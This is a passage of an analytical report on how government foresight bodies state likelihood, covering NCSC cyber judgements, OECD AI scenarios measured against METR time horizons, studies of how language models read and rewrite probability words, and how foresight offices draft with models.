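Checking the NCSC's record requires judgements with a number, a deadline and an outcome that outsiders can observe. The yardstick supplies the number, but the wording of the judgements often leaves the deadline or the outcome unclear.

In January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. Soon after that period ended, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using AI in their operations, so the judgement was probably right. But the judgement is about AI's effect, and nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without it. The NCSC suggested that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would show that attackers had used AI effectively. This is a weak test, since attacks could also rise because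 of a war or a new ransomware gang.

The same assessment called it "unlikely" that attackers would achieve "more advanced uses" of AI before 2025. The deadline is again clear, but the NCSC did not specify which uses count as advanced, though it mentions advanced malware generation as an example. Bengio and colleagues list growing evidence of AI use in real attacks among developments since January 2025. This is consistent with the judgement but does not prove it.

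This judgement also depended on the NCSC's assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI. Suppose the analysts put the chance of advanced uses at 30% without a breakthrough. If they also saw a 10% chance of a breakthrough, which would raise the chance of advanced uses to 90%, the overall probability would be:

0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.36

That is just above the yardstick's range for "unlikely", which ends at about 35%. All three inputs are invented. An official who overlooks the assumption will therefore underestimate the risk. Correcting for this requires the chance of a breakthrough, which the NCSC did not give.

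One judgement from May 2025 has held up well. The NCSC considered it "highly likely" that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions to 2027, by improving existing techniques rather than creating new kinds of threat. On 24 November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

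Both halves of the forecast came true, and the second could easily have failed. If "highly likely" means 85%, the Brier score is (1 − 0.85)² ≈ 0.02, which is very good. The main reason for caution is that the NCSC decides which attacks count as novel, so it is grading its own forecast.

The judgement that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" are unlikely "to 2027" is still open. It isn't clear when the period ends, since "to 2027" could mean the start or end of that year. The attacks the NCSC described in November 2026 involved people using automated tools, so on that evidence the judgement still held in early December. But an outsider may not be able to tell whether a person was steering an attack, and a government that knew of a fully automated one might keep it secret.

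Even a clear result would be weak evidence of the NCSC's skill. If "unlikely" means 30%, the score will be 0.09 if no such attack occurs and 0.49 if one does, but even a perfectly calibrated agency would see three in ten of its 30% events happen. A fair test would need many such judgements, and the 2025 assessment has only one "unlikely".

The hardest judgement to score is the "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. It applies only if defences lag or do not change, so if they improve even slightly, there may be nothing to score. If the condition holds, a forecast of 45% scores 0.20 if systems do not become more vulnerable and 0.30 if they do, barely different from the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% scores either way.

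Better wording would solve most of these problems. The forecast about the time between disclosure and exploitation needs only a named dataset and a date, because it already gives a measurable quantity and a starting point of "days". For automated attacks, the NCSC could have written something like "by 31 December 2027, the UK government will publicly describe an intrusion in which no person intervened between the choice of target and the theft of data". This is narrower than what the analysts care about and would miss secret cases, but two people who disagreed about AI could agree on whether the event had happened.

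### A stall that events have overtaken

Scenarios are usually harder to check than forecasts, but Hobbs and colleagues made theirs unusually concrete by giving each a figure for the software tasks that AI could complete in mid-2030. The figures extend measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find an AI system's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the system should succeed half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

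| OECD scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Plateaus at double its 2025 level | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Keeps doubling at the same rate, about every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Over a month |

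AI systems passed the stall scenario's four-hour ceiling before the OECD published the paper in February 2026. The paper's evidence runs to October 2025. On 19 December 2025, METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the model's 50% time horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes.

METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, which may have changed that exact figure, but later models far exceeded it. GO-Science cites a time horizon of 12 hours as of February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is ten times the stall ceiling.

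It is also close to the level that "Progress Slows" reaches in 2030. The OECD's "days" appear to be 24-hour days. Two hours in mid-2025, doubled every seven months for five years, comes to about 760 hours, which is 32 days of 24 hours or 95 working days of eight. The OECD gives 24 days for "Progress Continues", which is much closer to 32 than to 95. Two days would then be 48 hours of human work, not much more than a working week. On this measure, AI had nearly reached the "Progress Slows" level for mid-2030 by the end of 2026.

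METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. It had already described those tasks as "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. The November results come from a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), who produced this update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in its title that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

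Equal multiples of the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early growth less impressive, but it doesn't discount the later growth past the four-hour mark, which is well above that range.

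The "50%" in a model's time horizon is its average success rate across tasks of that length, though it is easy to misread as an even chance on each one. METR reports that GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Parts of the stall narrative still describe AI at the end of 2026. Hobbs and colleagues wrote that AI systems in that future would need substantial human support. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work, and none met its standard for an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff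 found none of the evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

But AI has already advanced too far for the best systems of mid-2030 to closely resemble those of 2025, which is the scenario's main claim. Progress could still stop. Hobbs and colleagues mention a future in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. AI would then stall at a much higher level, with systems that can do a week of programming, and a department would need different plans.

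An unranked set of scenarios cannot show any of this. Each scenario is either plausible or not, and "Progress Stalls" stays alongside the other three until someone revises the paper. An official who tests a policy equally against all four futures in December 2026 spends a quarter of the effort on one that can no longer happen as written.

If the futures had probabilities, the official could update them. Suppose a planner in 2025 had given the four futures, in the order of the table, probabilities of 10%, 35%, 40% and 15%. With the stall ruled out, the planner would divide the other three by their sum, 0.9, and get about 39%, 44% and 17%.

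The planner should probably shift further towards the faster futures. Starting from GPT-5's result in August 2025, the time horizon would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026 at the old rate of progress, or about 11 hours with the acceleration the OECD assumed. The reported figure was around 40 hours. The poor results on tasks that need judgement are a reason not to shift too far, since the OECD's fastest scenario requires human-level ability at almost everything, and AI has improved most easily at programming.

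### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

Scenario planners have a serious case for leaving out numerical probabilities. GO-Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where "outcomes and even the range of possibilities are unknown", and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. Its scenarios are meant to expose blind spots and challenge officials' assumptions. A planner might reasonably fear that if one scenario is labelled 45% likely, officials will prepare for it and ignore the rest. The OECD's experts also disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions, so an average could look far more reliable than it was.

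An official deciding whether to intervene needs the probability of harm without intervention, which is the p in p × L > C. This answers a further, technical objection. GO-Science writes its scenarios as if the UK government will not intervene, but it called such inaction "implausible" in its 2025 report, so each scenario, taken literally, describes a world that nobody expects.

Planners can argue that stress-testing a policy doesn't require a probability. If the policy collapses in one scenario and a small change would save it, the official should make the change regardless of how likely the scenario is. This is right when the change costs almost nothing, but when it costs real money, the official needs some way to decide whether protecting against the scenario is worth the expense.

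An official who refuses to assign a probability can instead minimise the worst regret. If the official needlessly buys the measure that costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, the regret is 1. If the official doesn't buy it and suffers the loss, the regret is 20 − 1 = 19, so the official should buy it. This method favours any measure that averts a loss of more than twice its cost, as the expected-loss rule does when p is 50%. The official therefore acts as if every scenario in the set had an even chance.

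A government that uses the regret method can spend much more to prevent a scenario than the expected loss. If a scenario has a 3% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 5, the expected loss is 0.15, but under this method the government would still spend 1 to prevent it. The decision then depends almost entirely on which scenarios the foresight team included, and the team may have chosen them because they were interesting.

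Critics also reply that readers will supply probabilities whether or not the authors do, like the quiz takers who read "could happen" as 40%. An official who tries to be neutral by weighting all scenarios equally gets a number that depends on how the authors divided up the future rather than on evidence about AI. "Take-Off", in which AI surpasses human experts at almost everything, is one of GO-Science's five scenarios, which suggests 20%. But GO-Science also groups the five into three technological trajectories, and "Take-Off" is the only scenario in one of them, which suggests 33%. The closest OECD scenario is one of four, which suggests 25%.

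The critics seem right that readers supply their own probabilities when a report leaves them out. It is less clear that printed probabilities would improve decisions, because nobody has compared reports with and without them among officials who work on AI. The planners are also right that a probability attached to a whole narrative means little when the narratives overlap.

A foresight team could avoid that problem by keeping the narratives and assigning probabilities to measurable outcomes instead. Bengio and colleagues move in this direction by presenting the OECD's scenarios alongside separate forecasts of AI capabilities, which they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Using the OECD's figures as boundaries, forecasters could give the chance that the software time horizon in mid-2030 will be under 4 hours, between 4 hours and 2 days, between 2 and 24 days, or longer. These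 outcomes cover every case without overlapping, so their probabilities must add up to 100%, and anyone could score the forecasts later. By January 2026, readers would have seen the probability of the first outcome drop to nearly zero.

GO-Science warns that METR's data don't directly measure messier kinds of work or how quickly organisations adopt AI. Officials who worry about jobs or cyber attacks would therefore need forecasts of those as well, and someone would have to keep them up to date.

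## How language models read and write likelihood words

When a language model shortens an assessment, it reads a word such as "unlikely" in the source and then chooses wording for the summary. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately. Some ask models what percentage a likelihood term stands for, and others compare how certain a text sounds before and after a model rewrites it. Recent large models give the terms roughly the same percentages as people do, but when they rewrite a sentence, they often change how certain it sounds.

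### Early tests

Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, tested two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on pairs of sentences for which people had already judged how probable the second was, given the first. For example, if a man in a white shirt is taking a picture, it is certain that a man takes a picture. A model was correct if it gave a higher score to the likelihood word that matched people's judgment than to one at least 40 percentage points off. GPT-2 got 46% right and RoBERTa 53%, compared with 50% for guessing and about 90% for two researchers. After further training on such examples, RoBERTa reached 84%, so even a small model could learn the task.

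*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared later models' answers with those from a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's for 12 of 17 terms, and GPT-3.5's for 11. GPT-4's median matched the human median for "almost certain" and "highly likely" but differed by 15 points for "likely". GPT-4's median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points when the prompts were in Chinese instead of English.

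The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could choose a likelihood term based on data. In one question, GPT-4 was given 20 heights, 12 of them below 99, and had to choose how likely the next one was to be below 99 from five options ranging from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". GPT-4 did better than chance on all four of the researchers' measures of consistency, but it tended to give the same term across questions whose probabilities should have differed.

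### Eleven terms and nineteen models

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* covers 19 newer models from six developers. The researchers asked each model ten times to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven terms. They stated in every question that 0 means the event will definitely not happen, because some models had reversed the scale in preliminary tests.

The models ranked the terms in the same order as Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. They put "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people put them, but rated most of the other terms higher. "Possible" averaged about 51, against about 37 for people, and its ratings varied more between models than those of any other term. The upward shift was statistically significant for both positive and negative terms. It may be slightly larger for negative ones such as "unlikely", but the evidence is weak.

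The researchers also checked whether opposites balance. They define the complementarity gap as:

D = mean(term) + mean(antonym) − 100

If "unlikely" averages 20 and "likely" averages 80, D is zero. Wark's intelligence analysts put them at 20 and 70, so D was −10. The safeguard in the earlier example lost the same 10 points when "unlikely to fail" became "likely to work".

| Pair of terms | D for the 19 models | D for people (Mosteller and Youtz) |
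|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −0.1 | −2 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.3 | −7 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.3 | −15 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.8 | −16 |

Rewording "unlikely to fail" as "likely to work" lowers the safeguard's implied chance of working by about 4 points on the models' numbers and by 15 on the human averages. A model could therefore make this edit while treating the two versions as nearly equivalent, and readers would have noticeably less faith in the safeguard.

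A gap close to zero does not mean that the models interpret the terms better. A model that put "unlikely" at 45 and "likely" at 55 would also have a gap of zero. The models' gap for this pair is smaller because their two averages add up to about 11 points more than the human averages, or roughly 5 points per term. That shift is small compared with the differences between people. In Kucharski's quiz, the middle 80% of readings of "unlikely" ran from 5% to 30%.

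The choice of human benchmark matters as well. Kucharski's medians of 20% and 75% give a gap of −5, almost the same as the models'. Mosteller and Youtz published their averages in 1990, so part of the apparent shift may come from changes in how people use the words. (Medians and averages can differ too, so the comparison is rough.)

The researchers then repeated the questions and asked for a short explanation with each number. Most models' answers varied less from one attempt to the next, but the models differed more from each other, and their numbers stayed above the human averages.

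A few models gave worse answers when they explained them. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, put "impossible" near zero in some attempts, at 50% in others and at 90% in at least one. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% after working out how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing. Several larger models became less consistent only on "possible", perhaps because their explanations drew on different senses of the word, which people also disagree about.

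### From number to word and back

A model that turns an analyst's 30% into "unlikely" should also turn "unlikely" back into something near 30%. The researchers tested this by giving a model a number and asking for a word or short phrase that described it, then asking in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. If a model turns 43 into "about even" and then "about even" into 50, the error is 7 points. Each model made 150 of these round trips, starting from random numbers between 0 and 100.

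If the correct answers are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a model that guesses at random will be off by 33.3 points on average, and a model that always answers 50 will be off by 25. A useful model therefore needs an average error below 25 points.

No model with a limited vocabulary can reach zero either. Suppose it only ever returns k different numbers, evenly spaced. Each of them covers a stretch of the scale 100/k points wide, and a random number in that stretch is a quarter of its width from the middle on average. The lowest possible error is therefore:

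(100/k) ÷ 4 = 25/k

GPT-5.4 returned nine different numbers, so its lowest possible error was 25/9, or 2.8 points. Its actual error was 5.0 points, and the other 2.2 came from inconsistency or badly spaced numbers. The table shows the two models with the lowest errors, one from the middle of the ranking, and the five with the highest errors.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Floor | Average error |
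|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemma4 26B | 17 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The last four did worse than a model that always answered 50. The researchers shuffled each model's answers among its starting numbers 5,000 times to see how often chance alone would do as well. For Mistral-7B, chance did as well in about 10% of the shuffles, so its answers may have been unrelated to the questions. The result for Llama3-8B was borderline. Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano clearly responded to the starting number, but their answers were inaccurate.

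All four are small models. Size seems to matter within families too, since Gemma4 26B had a far lower error than Gemma4 8B. An office that runs a small model on its own computers to keep drafts confidential should probably not let it choose likelihood terms.

When the best models convert a probability to words and back, they lose about as much accuracy as a perfect user of an official scale would. Replacing every number from 0 to 100 with the middle of its range on the US scale gives an average error of about 4.6 points (counting the outer ranges as 0–5% and 95–100%). GPT-5.5, using its own choice of words, had an average error of 4.5 points.

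This tests only whether the model is consistent with itself, though, not whether readers give the words the same meanings. A model that always wrote "unlikely" for 60% and read it back as 60% would have no error on that number.

The number that a model gives for a term may also differ from how often the model is right when it uses that term. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human readings of 115 expressions and had models use such expressions when answering questions in maths, science and medicine. They then used the human readings to convert the wording of each answer into a confidence score. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of maths problems.

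Duan and colleagues therefore fitted a separate number to each expression for each model, based on how often answers that used it were correct. If a model writes "possible" in 100 answers and 80 are right (invented figures), "possible" in that model's output corresponds to about an 80% chance of being correct, whatever people think the word means. An office could use this method only where it can check the answers, which it cannot yet do for forecasts for 2030.

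### When the model disagrees with the source

An official who reads an AI-written summary wants to know how likely the source considered an event, even if the model would estimate it differently. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether models separate a speaker's estimate from their own. They showed 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was.

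Some of the sentences were about things no reader could know, such as whether a stranger's boss had two pets. On these, seven of the ten models were closer to the typical human answer than individual people were on average. Their answers also varied much less than people's. Asking a model several times therefore won't show a writer how widely readers will disagree about a term.

Other sentences concerned common knowledge, and half of those statements were false. Whether a statement is true should not affect the answer, because the question is what the speaker thinks. Yet the six best models gave lower numbers for the same terms when the statement was false, by 7 points on average. The gap was much smaller for people. For "possible", the models' gap was almost 50 points. This effect might be called belief contamination, where a model's "belief" means only the answer it would give if asked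 whether the statement is true.

The researchers give an example from ChatGPT in June 2024 that suggests the same thing can happen in writing. They asked it for headlines for two passages, each reporting that scientists considered a claim "probable". When the claim was that human activities are the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this. When the claim was that early vaccination increases the chances of autism, it mentioned only a "possible link". Neither headline conveys how sure the scientists in the passage were, though many readers would welcome the caution in the second.

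Forecasts about AI could be vulnerable to this because a model's training text is always older than the report it is summarising. If the report calls a development "likely" but most of the training text treated it as far-fetched, the summary may make it sound less likely. This is speculation for now, because the experiment used trivia and no one seems to have repeated it with forecasts.

### What rewriting does to hedges

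A hedge is any wording that makes a claim less certain, including likelihood terms and verbs such as "suggest". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to hedges when models rewrite text. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and also rewrote them as newspaper copy. The same models paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and also simplified them for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and picked the more certain one. In a check against 129 people, its judgments were closer to their consensus than the average individual's were, although the people did not agree with each other very well.

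Even plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model. Rewriting them in newspaper style raised the figure to as much as 75%. The judge found a change in only 24% of human-written news versions of the same findings. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

Larger models did not reliably do better. When rewriting newspaper text, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 75% of sentences and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed 56%, but the largest GPT-5.4 model changed a slightly higher share than the smallest.

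Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase. A judgement might follow either pattern as it passes through a draft, an edit and a ministerial briefing, if a model is used at each stage.

The researchers found fewer changes when models worked on whole documents. Between 15% and 25% of the claims in 500 academic abstracts changed in certainty, with 3 to 11 times as many increases as decreases. In full radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed. These figures are less reliable because the researchers have not checked the document comparisons against human judgement in the same way. Radiologists have settled conventions for expressing uncertainty, which may help to preserve their hedges.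 If so, summaries might preserve the hedges in an assessment written with the UK yardstick better than those in scenario prose full of "could" and "may".

Making a sentence sound more certain can raise or lower the probability it conveys. A rewrite can turn "likely" into "will" or "unlikely" into "will not". In the second case, an official reading the summary would see no reason to pay for protection against an event that the analysts had put at 30%.

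Asking a model to improve the prose seems especially risky. In a small test, *Paper Pilot* (2026) asked two models to make carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling" for a leading journal. In all 45 cases, the models strengthened the claims or added unsupported ones. The word "compelling" probably encouraged this. Strict rules against unsupported changes helped, but the models still removed some hedges.

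Abstracts on machine learning have also become less hedged since language models arrived. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of about 23%. The drop is consistent with the experiments but does not prove that language models caused it.

Counting hedges can also mislead. In summaries of Japanese YouTube videos about medicine, *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found fewer hedges overall but more formal ones. Such a summary could sound more carefully qualified than its source while conveying less of the speaker's doubt. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that when a model weakens a claim, it may be correcting an exaggeration or adding a doubt that the source never raised, and only a comparison with the source can show which.

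Summaries can keep a likelihood term but lose the conditions attached to it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,300 model-written summaries with the original abstracts. The summaries had about twice the odds of containing a generalised conclusion (coefficient 0.693; e^0.693 ≈ 2.0). This is the same kind of loss as dropping "fully" and "end-to-end" from the NCSC's judgement on automated attacks.

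Why models make text more certain is unclear. Their own beliefs about the claims don't seem to explain most of it. When Belem and colleagues asked the models in the rewriting study whether they supported each scientific claim, the answers had almost no correlation with the changes in certainty. The models may have learned the confident style of science journalism from their training text. Post-training on human preferences may also contribute, because earlier research on question answering found that raters penalised expressions of uncertainty. Neither of these last two explanations has been tested on rewriting.

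Instructions reduce these changes but don't prevent them. When the researchers told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty, the share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. Increases and decreases became about equally common, which would keep the average certainty of a long report about right. But an official who acts on one sentence would still face a risk of about 40% that its certainty had changed.

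### Whether a model keeps to an official scale

No published study seems to have tested whether language models follow an official probability scale in their drafts when told to. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit poses the research question of how to verify that models comply with Directive 203, which contains the US scale, but reports no results. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, found no paper in which a model fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which includes calibrated confidence levels.

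The closest evidence comes from medicine, where official definitions also conflict with ordinary usage. The European Commission defines a "rare" side effect as one that affects up to 1 in 1,000 people and a "common" one as affecting up to 1 in 10. Vanderbilt Health (2026) reports a study in which language models readily built on and amplified lay misunderstandings of these terms. The terms describe how often side effects occur in patients, so the result may not apply to words such as "unlikely".

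The experiments on likelihood terms suggest that a large model could follow a scale when its task is simple. The best models use their own vocabulary consistently, and a seven-term scale is a short instruction. Summarising is probably harder, because about 40% of rewritten sentences changed in certainty even when the instructions forbade it. Some official ranges also conflict with ordinary usage, such as the UK yardstick's range for "realistic possibility".

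A department could test this in an afternoon by giving a model the yardstick and 19 probabilities, from 5% to 95% in steps of five, and asking for a one-sentence judgement for each. At 50%, the output should state that the yardstick has no term. The department could then check whether each judgement keeps its term and conditions when the model summarises all the sentences. Repeating the test with deliberately odd definitions, such as "unlikely" for 60–70%, would show whether the model follows the table or ordinary usage.

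### Forecasts that never reach the page

Language models can also forecast in numbers, and on short-term questions they now do about as well as professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The choice of system still matters, since a team of all 274 AI entrants trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual AI system.

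The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about the most accurate human forecasters. It is weaker evidence because the institute last collected those forecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate. The forecasting firm Good Judgment disputes the result in *Not So Fast* and reports that language models have not matched its superforecasters in its client work, though the sample is small. It also cites the large leads that Metaculus's professional forecasters used to have, which had almost disappeared by 2026.

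An office that asks a model only for a paragraph may therefore lose a useful number. Suppose an AI system would put the chance of an attack at 27% if asked, but in the paragraph it writes "unlikely", correctly following the UK yardstick. The typical reader in Kucharski's quiz takes that to mean 20%, the break-even point for the £10 million defence against a £50 million loss. At 27%, the expected loss is £13.5 million, which is more than the defence costs, so the office would have had a clear reason to buy it.

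However, the word "unlikely" in a draft may not reflect any forecast. The systems on Metaculus were built to forecast, whereas a model writing a paragraph chooses a word that continues the sentence well. An office that wants the model's forecast should ask for the number and record it before asking for the sentence. Even then, a good record on questions that close within months is weak evidence that a forecast about 2030 will be accurate. If the model is only editing an expert's judgement, the draft should keep the expert's number.

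## How foresight offices use language models to draft

Most foresight offices use a language model for particular steps in a study, such as summarising evidence or suggesting scenarios, and then edit what it produces. Offices rarely use one to produce a whole study.

In mid-2025, the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. Two-thirds already used AI in their work, according to the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Of these users, 69% used it to analyse or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning.

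Those percentages cover only the respondents who used AI. About 42% of all respondents used it to develop scenarios (0.67 × 0.63). Developing scenarios could mean anything from asking for a few ideas to having a model write the narratives, so the share who used AI to draft scenario text is probably lower.

Most respondents used AI for simple research tasks, which sped up their work by about 10–15%. A smaller group used it to suggest scenarios or criticise their own ideas, and very few had built it into the whole process. Government staff were less confident than others. Only 53% of them thought they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 93% in the private sector. Some also said that data security rules limited their use of AI.

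The benefit users mentioned most often was saving time (39%), followed by handling large amounts of data (17%) and new ideas (12%). Only 7% mentioned better or broader work. Their most common worry was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output (30%). Others disliked having to check claims whose sources they could not see (12%), or noticed a bias towards English-language, Western and historical material (10%). Checking may therefore take up some of the time saved on drafting.

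Among users, 43% called AI highly useful or essential, compared with 16% of non-users. The World Economic Forum concludes that experience raises people's opinion of AI. The gap could also arise because people who expect little from AI never start using it and those who find it useless stop.

The sample came from three professional networks run by the Forum, the OECD and the Dubai Future Foundation. People interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, and the paper gives no response rate. Only about 111 respondents used AI, so even in a random sample the 63% figure for scenarios would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The survey is about a year and a half old, and use has probably grown since.

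### A scenario set in seven prompts

*Instant Scenarios*, published by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, describes a procedure that any office could copy. Two staff members explain how, with minutes to do a job that normally takes weeks, they made scenarios for internal strategy meetings, one about communications and one about a research programme with a partner facing political change.

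Before opening a chatbot, they defined the purpose of the exercise. They then mapped their own organisation, the players it deals with, and wider factors such as elections and cybersecurity. This took about half their time. They then used seven prompts, and advise users to correct each answer before sending the next prompt.

| Prompt | What the model does | What a person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Studies the background | Descriptions of the organisation, the players around it and the wider factors |
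| 2 | Lists the organisation's most important objectives | Corrections |
| 3 | Lists changes among the players that could plausibly disrupt those objectives | A time frame if it matters, and any forecasts or early signs of change from the office's own scanning |
| 4 | Lists the most surprising and impactful changes in the wider factors | The same as for prompt 3 |
| 5 | Combines these changes into four contrasting stories with catchy names | A check for invented facts and politically sensitive ideas, and a decision on whether to keep all four |
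| 6 | Writes two strategic questions for each story | Corrections |
| 7 | Puts the stories into a table of changes, opportunities, threats and questions | Corrections |

Prompts 2 to 4 ask the model to pick the most important objectives and disruptions. That is much of the analysis in a foresight study, although the staff members stress that the model only writes and that people do the thinking. The office's own forecasts are optional at that stage, so an office without any could end up with four polished stories in which every disruption came from the model.

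Prompt 5 also has the model turn two lists into four "coherent" stories in one step, so nobody can see which combinations it left out, whereas GO-Science published its count at each stage. An office could fix this by asking the model which changes could not happen together and having experts check the answer.

None of the prompts includes a question about likelihood. Suppose an office writes in its background material that the NCSC considers fully automated cyber attacks "unlikely" by 2027. Such an attack would be a natural answer to prompt 4, which is about surprising changes. It would then become an event in a story in prompt 5 and an entry under "threats" in prompt 7. An official who sees only the table could easily take it for a risk assessment. An extra row with the NCSC's original wording would prevent this.

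The OECD staff members call the method "fast-food foresight". They recommend it for informal discussions among critical colleagues and warn that the results would need thorough review before official publication.

### Structured questions in the Finnish Parliament

The Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future has used language models for published studies. Its foresight method, the Radical Technology Inquirer, tracks 100 emerging technologies and how each could change 20 areas of society, such as health care and logistics. Assessing all 2,000 combinations is a lot of work for a panel of experts.

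In 2024, the committee launched a trial on a single technology, humanoid robots. EPTA's *AI-assisted technology foresight*, a project page from the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices, gives the team's aims as reducing the labour involved and learning how best to use retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's prompt.

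*Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model in three stages. The team first refined the descriptions of 20 areas so that the model could work with them. The model then identified possible effects of the robots over several rounds, and finally helped to assess those effects systematically. Experts decided which effects mattered. The foreword states that AI did not write the report for the team.

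The researchers found that open questions produced the most probable and best-known answers. They got a wider range by making the model look for links between the robots and specific goals in each area. These answers included insurance markets for robots, emotional attachment to robot avatars, and criminals using robots to stay anonymous. The team judged the results more comprehensive than what experts had previously produced with the method.

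The team was judging its own trial, and a longer list of effects is not necessarily better. The finding about open questions is still useful to anyone who copies the OECD's procedure, because prompts 3 and 4 are open questions. An office could instead ask how each factor might affect each objective, one factor at a time.

The examples in the Finnish summary, such as large-scale unemployment in manufacturing, are short phrases without likelihood terms. A reader can't tell from such a phrase whether the model, or the experts who kept the phrase, would rate the effect as nearly certain or barely possible.

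The committee's next study covered all 100 technologies. In *Societal transformations 2026*, Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) put most of their material into an appendix of over 2,000 pages, which they designed mainly for AI systems to read. Readers can load it into a chatbot and ask questions, and Linturi has shared a ready-made version for ChatGPT. The team warns that the quality of the answers depends on the model, even with identical data and instructions.

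An official who asks the chatbot a question reads a sentence that a model has just written, rather than one that an editor has approved. Two officials who ask the same question may get different likelihood terms, in sentences that may not appear in the published report. The material includes criteria for scoring how mature each technology is and how much it would affect each area, but neither score is a probability. If experts also recorded a probability for each important outcome, the chatbot could copy the number instead of choosing a word.

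### How much time a model saves

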